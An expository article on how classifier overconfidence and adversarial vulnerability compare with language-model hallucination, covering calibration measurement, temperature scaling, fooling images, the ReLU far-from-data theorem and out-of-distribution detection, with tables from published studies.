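# Overconfidence and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning, and how they differ from generative hallucination

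## The errors being compared, and what would make them the same

Overconfidence, adversarial vulnerability and hallucination are errors of deep neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition and all the well-known chatbots. These networks pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly correct. A network is overconfident when the probabilities it assigns to its answers are higher than the rate at which those answers are correct. It is adversarially vulnerable when someone can make it err by deliberately changing an input, usually slightly. Researchers studied both problems closely in the 2010s, mainly in programs that label images. Hallucination, the output of false or unsupported content as if it were true, became a common complaint after chatbots reached the public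 in late 2022. Researchers disagree about whether it is one of the older errors under a new name or a new class of error.

Three published cases illustrate the range of errors. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made images that look like television static to people but that an image-labelling network classified as familiar objects, such as a motorcycle, with more than 99% probability. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to see, and a network's label for it changed to "gibbon". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Newer models still make this kind of error. In *Evaluating large language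 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different expansion.

In every case the wrong answer came with no sign of doubt, but the cases otherwise differ a good deal. The static has no correct label, whereas the network labeled the panda correctly until someone altered the picture. The dissertation has a real title, and the question about it was ordinary and unaltered.

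### What a classifier computes

The networks that mislabelled the static and the panda are classifiers: each assigns an input to one of a fixed list of labels. For every label on the list the network computes a raw score, known as a logit, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, as *Neural Clamping* (2022), a paper on correcting such probabilities, sets out:

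p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the raw score of label k, and K is the number of labels. The network predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose the list has only three labels and the scores are 4 for panda, 2 for gibbon and 0 for bucket. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Doubling every score keeps panda in first place but raises its probability to 98.2%. A network can therefore become much more confident without changing any of its answers.

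Softmax also forces the probabilities of the listed labels to add up to 1. If the labels are panda, gibbon and bucket, a picture of static still has all its probability divided among those three, unless the designers have added a label for "none of these". The formula doesn't guarantee that answers with 87% confidence are right 87 times in 100. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and it has to be measured. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of the time were not well calibrated.

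### What a language model computes

A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, the model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text before it, and the program then draws one token from that distribution. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

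The program can always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, so that a token with 10% probability comes up about one time in ten. In an example from a University of Washington lecture, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can produce "accordion Tuesday gravel". Practical systems often sample only from the more probable tokens.

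Each step of a language model's text generation closely resembles classification. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the model's last layer as a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. They note that an ordinary classifier has at most thousands of labels, while a language model has hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that random sampling may not select the highest-scoring token.

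An answer is also a chain of such steps, and its probability is the product of theirs. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole string has a probability of about 36%, so the model probably wouldn't produce the same string again even though each token was likely. A language model can also answer "I don't know", because that is a string of tokens like any other, whereas a classifier can return only what is on its list.

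### What the two kinds of model learn

Both kinds of model learn from examples. The training distribution is the probability distribution that generated those examples, and it describes which kinds of input occur and how often. A model's good results on new inputs generally hold for inputs from the same distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail on points that would occur very rarely in such data. For language models, *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that then receives a cooking recipe.

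The boundary of the training distribution is easier to draw for photographs than for a chatbot trained on much of the public internet. Xu (2025) points out in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that no collection of text contains every possible sum. A model that adds two long numbers correctly has therefore gone beyond its examples. A question can follow a familiar pattern even when its exact wording is new. It can also ask, in a familiar form, for a fact that the training text never contained.

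A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, which is called discriminative modelling. A generative model learns p(x), the probability of the data themselves. Rathkopf (2025) explains in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that learning p(x) lets a generative model produce samples that were not among its training examples.

A small calculation shows what p(y|x) leaves out. By Bayes' rule,

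p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Take two equally common labels, lion and motorcycle, and a particular picture of static. Say that this picture turns up among lion photographs with a probability of one in a trillion, and among motorcycle photographs with a probability of one in a billion. It practically never occurs in either group. But it is a thousand times likelier in one than in the other, so the probability of "motorcycle" given the picture is 1000/1001, or 99.9%. The near certainty is correct arithmetic and carries no information about how strange the picture is. (A real network only approximates p(y|x), and has no examples to guide it this far out, so the calculation does not explain how any particular network arrives at its number.)

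For a language model, p(x) is the probability of a text, computed as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A high p(x) means that the text resembles what people write, not that it is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that the training text carries no true-or-false labels, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language and must approximate their overall distribution. After the words "was born on", the probable continuations are dates, whether or not the training data included the right one.

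The two kinds of modelling are less distinct than their notation suggests, because each factor in the product is the probability of a token given earlier tokens, which has the form p(y|x). A language model can therefore be seen as a classifier at each step or as a system that composes whole paragraphs. Much of the disagreement about hallucination follows from which of these views is taken. Liu and colleagues work from the single step, while Rathkopf works from the finished output.

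### A probability and an assertion

The word "confident" is a second source of confusion. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an image classifier that can run in two modes, one that returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and one that returns just "airplane". The computation is the same, but in the second mode a reader can't tell whether the classifier was nearly certain or only slightly favored airplane. Chatbots normally run in something like the second mode, because the model computes probabilities but the text doesn't show them.

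Suppose a model spreads its probabilities for a stranger's birthday evenly over the calendar, so each date gets about 0.3%. Sampling picks one, and the reader sees "She was born on 10 September," with no sign of how low the model's confidence was. A model can also use cautious wording for a well-supported claim. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, concludes that the way a claim is delivered does not reliably indicate how well the evidence supports it.

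Token probabilities do not directly measure a model's confidence in a claim, because the claim's probability is spread over all the ways of wording it. For example, "10 September", "September 10" and "the tenth of September" are different strings for the same date. If a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", those words are also sampled text, and the figure need not match any probability inside the network.

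Research papers use "confident" in two senses. In work on calibration, it refers to a number. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it to describe wording, calling a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Two papers can therefore both report "confident errors" but measure different things.

### The dispute

One view is that hallucination needs no special explanation. In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*, Usama Fayyad, who directs the university's Institute for Experiential AI, objects to the word itself, arguing that chatbots make errors not very different from those of an economic forecasting model. Several researchers go further and equate hallucination with a specific older error, though they name different ones. Xu reduces it to the generalisation problem, the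 difficulty of getting unseen cases right after learning from a finite set of examples. Liu and colleagues compare it to a classifier having to pick a label from its list for an object whose class was missing from its training data. *LLM Lies*, a 2023 paper, describes hallucinations in its title as adversarial examples. Kalai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, trace them to "errors in binary classification", here meaning errors in telling valid statements from invalid ones.

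Hallucination cannot be identical to both overconfidence and adversarial vulnerability unless those two are the same error. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) come close to arguing that adversarial vulnerability and hallucination are one error, placing them at opposite ends of a single geometric trade-off. In their account, an image classifier fails because it reacts too sharply to small changes near the border between labels, while a language model fails because the prompt doesn't constrain its output enough.

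On the other side, Rathkopf describes "a new kind of error" that the model introduces by generating detailed, many-part outputs. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) separates hallucinations from ordinary mistakes, and cites a finding that models with low generalisation error can still hallucinate a great deal. This finding counts against Xu's reduction, but how strongly depends on whether the test of generalisation covered the same kinds of fact as the hallucinations. Kim and colleagues doubt that hallucination is a single phenomenon.

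The dispute matters in practice because a decade of work on detectors and defences may carry over to chatbots if hallucination is an old error. Liu and colleagues are trying to adapt some of these methods. If the error is new, the earlier work may be a poor guide.

### Four questions

It helps to ask separately whether two errors have the same definition, cause, warning signs and remedy, because asking only whether they are the same error is too coarse.

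Errors that fit the same definition can have different causes and remedies, as a question that Kim and colleagues borrow from psychology shows. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Suppose a child who has heard about the animals but never learned whose ark it was also says "two". Both give an unhesitating answer that accepts a false premise. The adult overlooked a fact that the child never knew. Nothing in either answer shows that it is wrong, but asking "Whose ark was it?" distinguishes the two cases. The adult needs to read more slowly, and the child needs to be told about Noah. Different errors can also share a cause and a remedy, as when a man who has lost his glasses boards the wrong bus and puts sugar in his soup.

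Any two errors count as the same under a broad enough description. A misclassified panda and a bad inflation forecast are both "wrong output", so that shared label is uninformative. Whether the errors are the same also depends on which definition of hallucination is used. Liu and colleagues count every incorrect response, Rathkopf excludes errors that the model merely inherited from its training data, and Kim and colleagues exclude responses that express uncertainty. For example, a chatbot that repeats a falsehood from its training text is hallucinating under Liu and colleagues' definition but not under Rathkopf's.

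A shared cause can also be too broad to be evidence that two errors are specially related. Learning from finite data, for example, contributes to nearly every error a network makes. A more useful shared cause would be specific enough that removing it should reduce both errors, which an experiment can test.

Warning signs are anything someone can measure without already having the right answer, such as a low probability, disagreement between repeated answers, or unusual activity in the network's inner layers. The natural test is to try a detector built for one error on the other. Even if the detector works on both, the result needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues propose one measurement for both of their errors, but a high value indicates a fragile image, while a low value indicates a risky prompt.

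Zhang and colleagues list quite different standard remedies for the two errors. Developers mostly counter adversarial examples by training the network on altered inputs. They counter hallucination by training the model further on instructions and human preferences, retrieving documents for it to draw on, and checking its finished answers. This suggests that the errors differ, but it may partly reflect which research community got to each problem first. A better test is whether a remedy for one error also helps with the other, provided the remedy is not something like more training data, which tends to help with almost anything.

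## Overconfidence on ordinary inputs

Researchers test a classifier for overconfidence by running it on a large set of labelled test images and comparing its confidence with its accuracy. They need many images because a single wrong answer cannot show overconfidence. If a network labels a photograph of a bear "panda" with 90% confidence, the mistake may be one of the ten expected in every hundred predictions made at that confidence. In the basic test, the images are unaltered and come from the same distribution as the training images.

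### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all the inputs that it labels with confidence p, the fraction it labels correctly is also p. In symbols,

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the label the network predicts, Y is the true label and P̂ is the network's confidence.

This condition covers only the network's first choice. A stricter condition requires the probability assigned to every class to match how often that class is correct. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example where the difference matters. If a system reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, the patient needs the 10% to be accurate too. Most published measurements, however, check only the first choice.

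Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and nobody can directly count how often a network is right at exactly 83.1%. The usual solution is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

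ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The sum runs over the bins. |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions. It makes 600 of them at 95% confidence and gets 85% of those right, and it makes the other 400 at 65% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

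ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

or 8%. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, a network that is too cautious can also score 0.08. Researchers check the direction with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated network follows the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it and an underconfident one lies above it.

### The deep networks of 2017

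Research from 2005 found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two possible labels. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues at Cornell University tested whether this still held for the much deeper networks of 2017, using six image datasets and four document datasets.

The main comparison was between LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and a newer design, a 110-layer ResNet. Both were tested on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet made far fewer mistakes, but its ECE was more than three times as high. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 89%, against an accuracy of 72%.

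| Network and test images | Wrong answers | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |

The CIFAR-100 result is an extreme case. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the two designs were much closer, and across all the tests ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. (Temperature scaling, in the last column, is a correction that the researchers applied after training.)

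They also varied one feature of a network at a time. ECE rose when they added layers, made the layers wider, or used batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train. It fell when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown what causes miscalibration, but the weight-decay result fits the explanation that later work developed.

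### Why training keeps raising confidence

Training reduces a network's log loss, or cross-entropy, rather than directly reducing the number of labels it gets wrong. For each training image, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In the panda example, doubling the raw scores from 4, 2 and 0 to 8, 4 and 0 cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02, although the label was already correct. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of 100%, which no finite scores can produce.

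A network that labels every training image correctly can therefore still reduce its loss by making its scores larger. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed the simple case of a linear classifier whose training examples can be separated perfectly by a straight boundary. They proved that under standard training the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the boundary moves slowly towards the position with the widest margin on either side. This helps explain why long training can improve the answers while making the probabilities less accurate. In one of their experiments, the loss on held-out data rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

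High confidence is harmless on training images that the network labels correctly, but larger scores also raise its confidence in the wrong labels it gives some new images. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes through the data. After the 150th pass, the average loss on the test images began to rise. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, and the whole increase came from misclassified images, as the network became more certain of its wrong answers.

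Stopping training earlier makes the network less accurate. In the Cornell experiments, the error rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss was getting worse. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the point in training with the best ECE, the network had a significantly higher error rate.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) describe the conflict more exactly in *Rethinking Early Stopping* by splitting the loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part that adjusting the probabilities after training could remove. Refinement error is the part that would remain after the best possible adjustment, and it depends on how well the network tells the classes apart. In an 18-layer ResNet, the two parts reached their lowest points at different times, so the common practice of stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. They recommend training until refinement error is lowest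 and then correcting the probabilities.

This cause of overconfidence requires a network that can fit its training set almost perfectly and that trains on the set many times. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained on their data only once are often well calibrated, but that they tend to lose this calibration when developers fine-tune them for a particular task.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

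Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. If training has pushed the panda scores to 8, 4 and 0, dividing them by a temperature of 2 brings them back to 4, 2 and 0 and lowers the confidence from 98.2% to 86.7%. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the order of the scores, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

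Engineers choose T by finding the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images kept out of training. The network's weights do not change, and the search takes a fraction of a second. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, this one number cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that fits thousands of numbers to the same held-out images, overfitted them and raised ECE to 25.49%. The simpler method's success suggests that the network was overconfident in much the same way across the whole test set.

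Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the ResNet's measured overconfidence but corrected none of its errors, so the network still mislabelled 27.83% of the test images. The method cannot identify which answers are wrong, and as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, it slightly lowers confidence in right ones too. Its benefit may also fade when the inputs differ from the held-out images.

Another approach changes the training loss. Mukhoti and colleagues recommend the focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A larger γ gives less weight to images that the network already labels correctly with high confidence. With γ = 2 and p = 0.9, the gradient that raises confidence is about 3% as large as under the ordinary log loss. In their experiments, focal loss produced better-calibrated networks, usually without reducing accuracy, and adding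 temperature scaling improved calibration further.

### Newer image models

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become more overconfident as they became larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). They found that several recent families were highly accurate and well calibrated. Two of the best were the Vision Transformer, which uses an architecture originally designed for language, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that LeNet and the ResNets rely on.

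Within families, there was still some tendency for larger models to be more accurate but less well calibrated. For example, the larger of two Vision Transformers had an error rate of 11.8% against 19.4% for the smaller one, but an ECE of 0.017 against 0.010. Differences between families mattered more, and neither size nor the amount of training data fully explained them. One ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether its initial training set contained 1.3 million images or 300 million. The researchers suspected that architecture was responsible for the differences between families, but did not isolate its effect.

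More recent measurements also complicate this result. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, tended to be underconfident on ordinary images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, whereas an older Vision Transformer labelled 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively.

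The cause of the newer models' underconfidence is unclear. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, training data and training methods as possible causes, but did not test them separately. One candidate is label smoothing, a training method that sets the target for the correct label a little below 100% and spreads the rest over the other labels. Minderer and colleagues had found strong underconfidence in only one model family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was also the only one trained with label smoothing. When Minderer and colleagues trained other networks with this method, it lowered those networks' confidence too.

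Older designs can also be underconfident. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports mild underconfidence in a Vision Transformer and a 50-layer ResNet that classify brain scans. The best temperature averaged 0.62, which raises confidence, and it reduced ECE from 0.066 to 0.020 for the transformer and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the ResNet. ResNets were among the overconfident networks of 2017, so architecture alone does not determine whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. The data also matter. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, a pattern that did not hold on ImageNet.

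Models that answer questions about images in words can be much more overconfident than image classifiers. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one such model averaged 99.9% confidence on 2,000 questions but answered 55.6% correctly. For image classifiers, overconfidence on ordinary inputs now appears to be a common result of particular training methods, and developers can usually correct most of it.

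### What a calibrated model can still get wrong

A model can be calibrated without being accurate or even useful. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, half the pictures in a collection show dogs and half show cats. A model that assigns a 50% probability of "dog" to every picture is perfectly calibrated, even though it does not distinguish dogs from cats.

A well-calibrated classifier also makes confident mistakes at a predictable rate. If it labels 10,000 images with 99% confidence each, it will get about 100 of them wrong. A single confident error is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. Reports of hallucination often consist of single examples, and one invented dissertation title is likewise not enough to determine whether a model's probabilities are too high in general.

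Averaging can also hide large differences in calibration between inputs. Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs, each with 80% confidence. It gets all 500 of the sharp ones right, but only 60% of the 500 blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated on the whole set. But it is underconfident by 20 points on the sharp photographs and overconfident by 20 points on the blurred ones, so a hospital that received only blurred images would have an overconfident model.

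A calibrated score is an average over all the inputs that receive that score. According to *Beyond calibration* (2022), a common mistake is to read it as the true probability for one particular input. High accuracy doesn't remove the problem, since a model can choose the more likely label every time and still give the wrong probability for each input. Researchers call the resulting error grouping loss. According to *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), they can put a lower bound on this loss but have difficulty showing that it is small.

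Calibration may also matter less than accuracy in practice. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that abstains when its confidence is low and passes the input to a person at a fixed cost. They compared pairs of models in which one was more accurate and the other better calibrated. The more accurate model usually cost less to use, except in a few cases where the system abstained very often.

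### How the bins affect the score

ECE depends on how the researcher chooses the bins, and wide bins can hide calibration errors. If the network in the 1,000-prediction example got 80% of the 400 less confident predictions right instead of 60%, it would be overconfident by 10 points on the other 600 and underconfident by 15 points on these 400. With two bins, the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 83%, so the ECE would be zero.

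Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins on an ImageNet classifier whose probabilities they had already corrected, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. The very low errors reported after temperature scaling may be underestimates for the same reason.

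Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains too few predictions to give a reliable accuracy. If every bin holds one prediction, each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model that always has 80% confidence would then show a gap of 0.2 when right and 0.8 when wrong, for an average ECE of 0.32. At 95% confidence, the average would be 0.095. Minderer and colleagues found that this noise adds less to the ECE of more accurate models. In their data, changing only the number of bins could reverse the relationship between accuracy and calibration. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports a similar reversal between 5 bins and 2,000.

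The number of bins can grow with the amount of test data, but only slowly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the number of predictions, so a test set a thousand times larger would justify ten times as many bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) calculates that once the bins are fine enough to reveal a small error, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) recommends bins that adapt to the data, because the ranking of models then depends less on the number of bins.

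These problems are too small to explain a fall from 16.53% to 1.26% on the same test images, but they make small differences between studies hard to interpret. For instance, Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins, while Hekler and colleagues used 15. Both groups also checked their conclusions with the log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probabilities and the correct answer. Neither measure needs bins, but both also depend on how well a model tells the classes apart, so its score can improve without its calibration improving.

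## High confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A classifier can be well calibrated on ordinary photographs and still label static with 99% confidence. Static is an extreme example of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a kind of input that the training data did not represent. A milder case is covariate shift, where the correct label is still one of the classifier's options, as when a network trained on sharp photographs receives a blurred one. In a semantic shift, the correct label is missing, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane. Every answer it can give is then wrong, so the best possible result is low confidence, though a classifier with ten labels can't report less than 10%.

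### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues found the static that a network labelled "motorcycle" by searching with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm started with random images, altered them at random and, for each label, kept the image that had received the network's highest confidence so far. The researchers had hoped that this would produce recognisable pictures.

One version of the search altered each pixel separately, which produced static. The other evolved small networks that computed a pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

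A LeNet trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was easier to fool than AlexNet, a larger network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Within 200 generations, LeNet's median confidence was 99.99% for both static and patterns, although neither looked like digits. AlexNet's median confidence in patterned images reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs. Its median for static was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though the program found static that scored at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 labels. The motorcycle was therefore an exception among the static images.

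The researchers also made fooling images without an evolutionary algorithm. They calculated how each pixel affected the probability of a chosen label, changed all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeated this until the network's confidence reached 99.99%.

Many patterned images contained a recognisable fragment of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Fragments often repeated many times across an image, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. This suggests that the network was responding to parts that distinguish one label from another, and that how those parts fit together had little effect.

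Some fooling images also worked on networks that weren't used to evolve them. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on either one, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6.1% of cases. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images. Even this is far more than chance with 1,000 possible labels, so the networks must have learned some of the same distinguishing features.

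Adding a label for fooling images and retraining the network did not solve the problem on MNIST. The researchers evolved new images against the retrained network, added them to the training set and retrained again, but after 15 rounds the final network still gave new fooling images 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same pattern generator under the new label. It had learned what that generator's images look like, which would not necessarily help with strange images from another source.

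These experiments show that fooling images exist and are easy to find, but not how often a camera would produce one. Unlike adversarial examples, fooling images lie far from any real photograph. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to a label can be much larger than the part occupied by that label's training examples. An image deep inside such a region can get very high confidence without resembling any of those examples.

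### Why confidence can grow with distance

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove a theorem that makes part of this suggestion precise. The theorem applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), and many standard image classifiers are networks of this kind. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

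For any given input, some units are on and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern of units stays the same, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network does too. The pattern changes at flat boundaries, which divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within one region, the score of label k is

f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

where v_k is a list of weights, one for each number in the input, and a_k is a constant.

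Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave it and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores of labels k and l is

α (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. The label with the largest v_k · x therefore outscores the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

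The theorem assumes that no two labels have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. It also excludes directions in which two labels tie exactly for first place, but these are a negligible share of all directions.

With two labels, confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). If the gap is 0.5α, confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10, even though the input at α = 10 is further from all the training data. Temperature scaling does not prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so confidence at α = 10 falls to 92.4%, but it reaches 99.3% at α = 20.

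The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from real photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the construction on random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they had to multiply the noise by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. After they clipped the values to the permitted range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images.

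Some classifiers that use softmax avoid high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example's contribution to the scores shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from all the examples, the scores are nearly equal, and so are the probabilities. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and described a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

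As a practical remedy, they included noise images in training and penalised high confidence on them. For each noise image, the procedure also searched similar images for the one that produced the highest confidence and trained on that. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten labels, without any loss of accuracy. Confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. It stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other objects but were the most similar of the three sets to the training images.

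### Low confidence as a warning sign

A classifier's confidence can be misleadingly high on unfamiliar inputs and still help to identify them, if it is usually higher on familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest such detector, which flags an input when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Their digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise. The detector still had an AUROC of 90%, meaning that a randomly chosen digit had higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

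| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Words in newspaper text | Words in tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Words in newspaper text | Words in blogs | 93% | 61% |

The last two rows come from a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The detector did little better than chance on blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are. This poor detection need not be harmful, since a word in a blog still has a correct label and the program may have assigned it.

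*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and provided a baseline that was hard for later methods to beat, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The baseline detector, which flags low-confidence predictions, can also pick out wrong answers on familiar inputs. It separated correct from incorrect answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%. Low confidence can therefore signal either an unfamiliar input or a wrong answer on a familiar one, but it does not show which.

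### Calibration as the inputs change

Images that are blurred, noisy or badly lit fall between ordinary photographs and static. They still have correct labels, so calibration can be measured on them in the usual way. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared several ways of obtaining probabilities, including temperature scaling and ensembles. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, ten in this case, that start from different random weights.

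The table gives the ECE across all the distortions. A quarter of the distorted test sets had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

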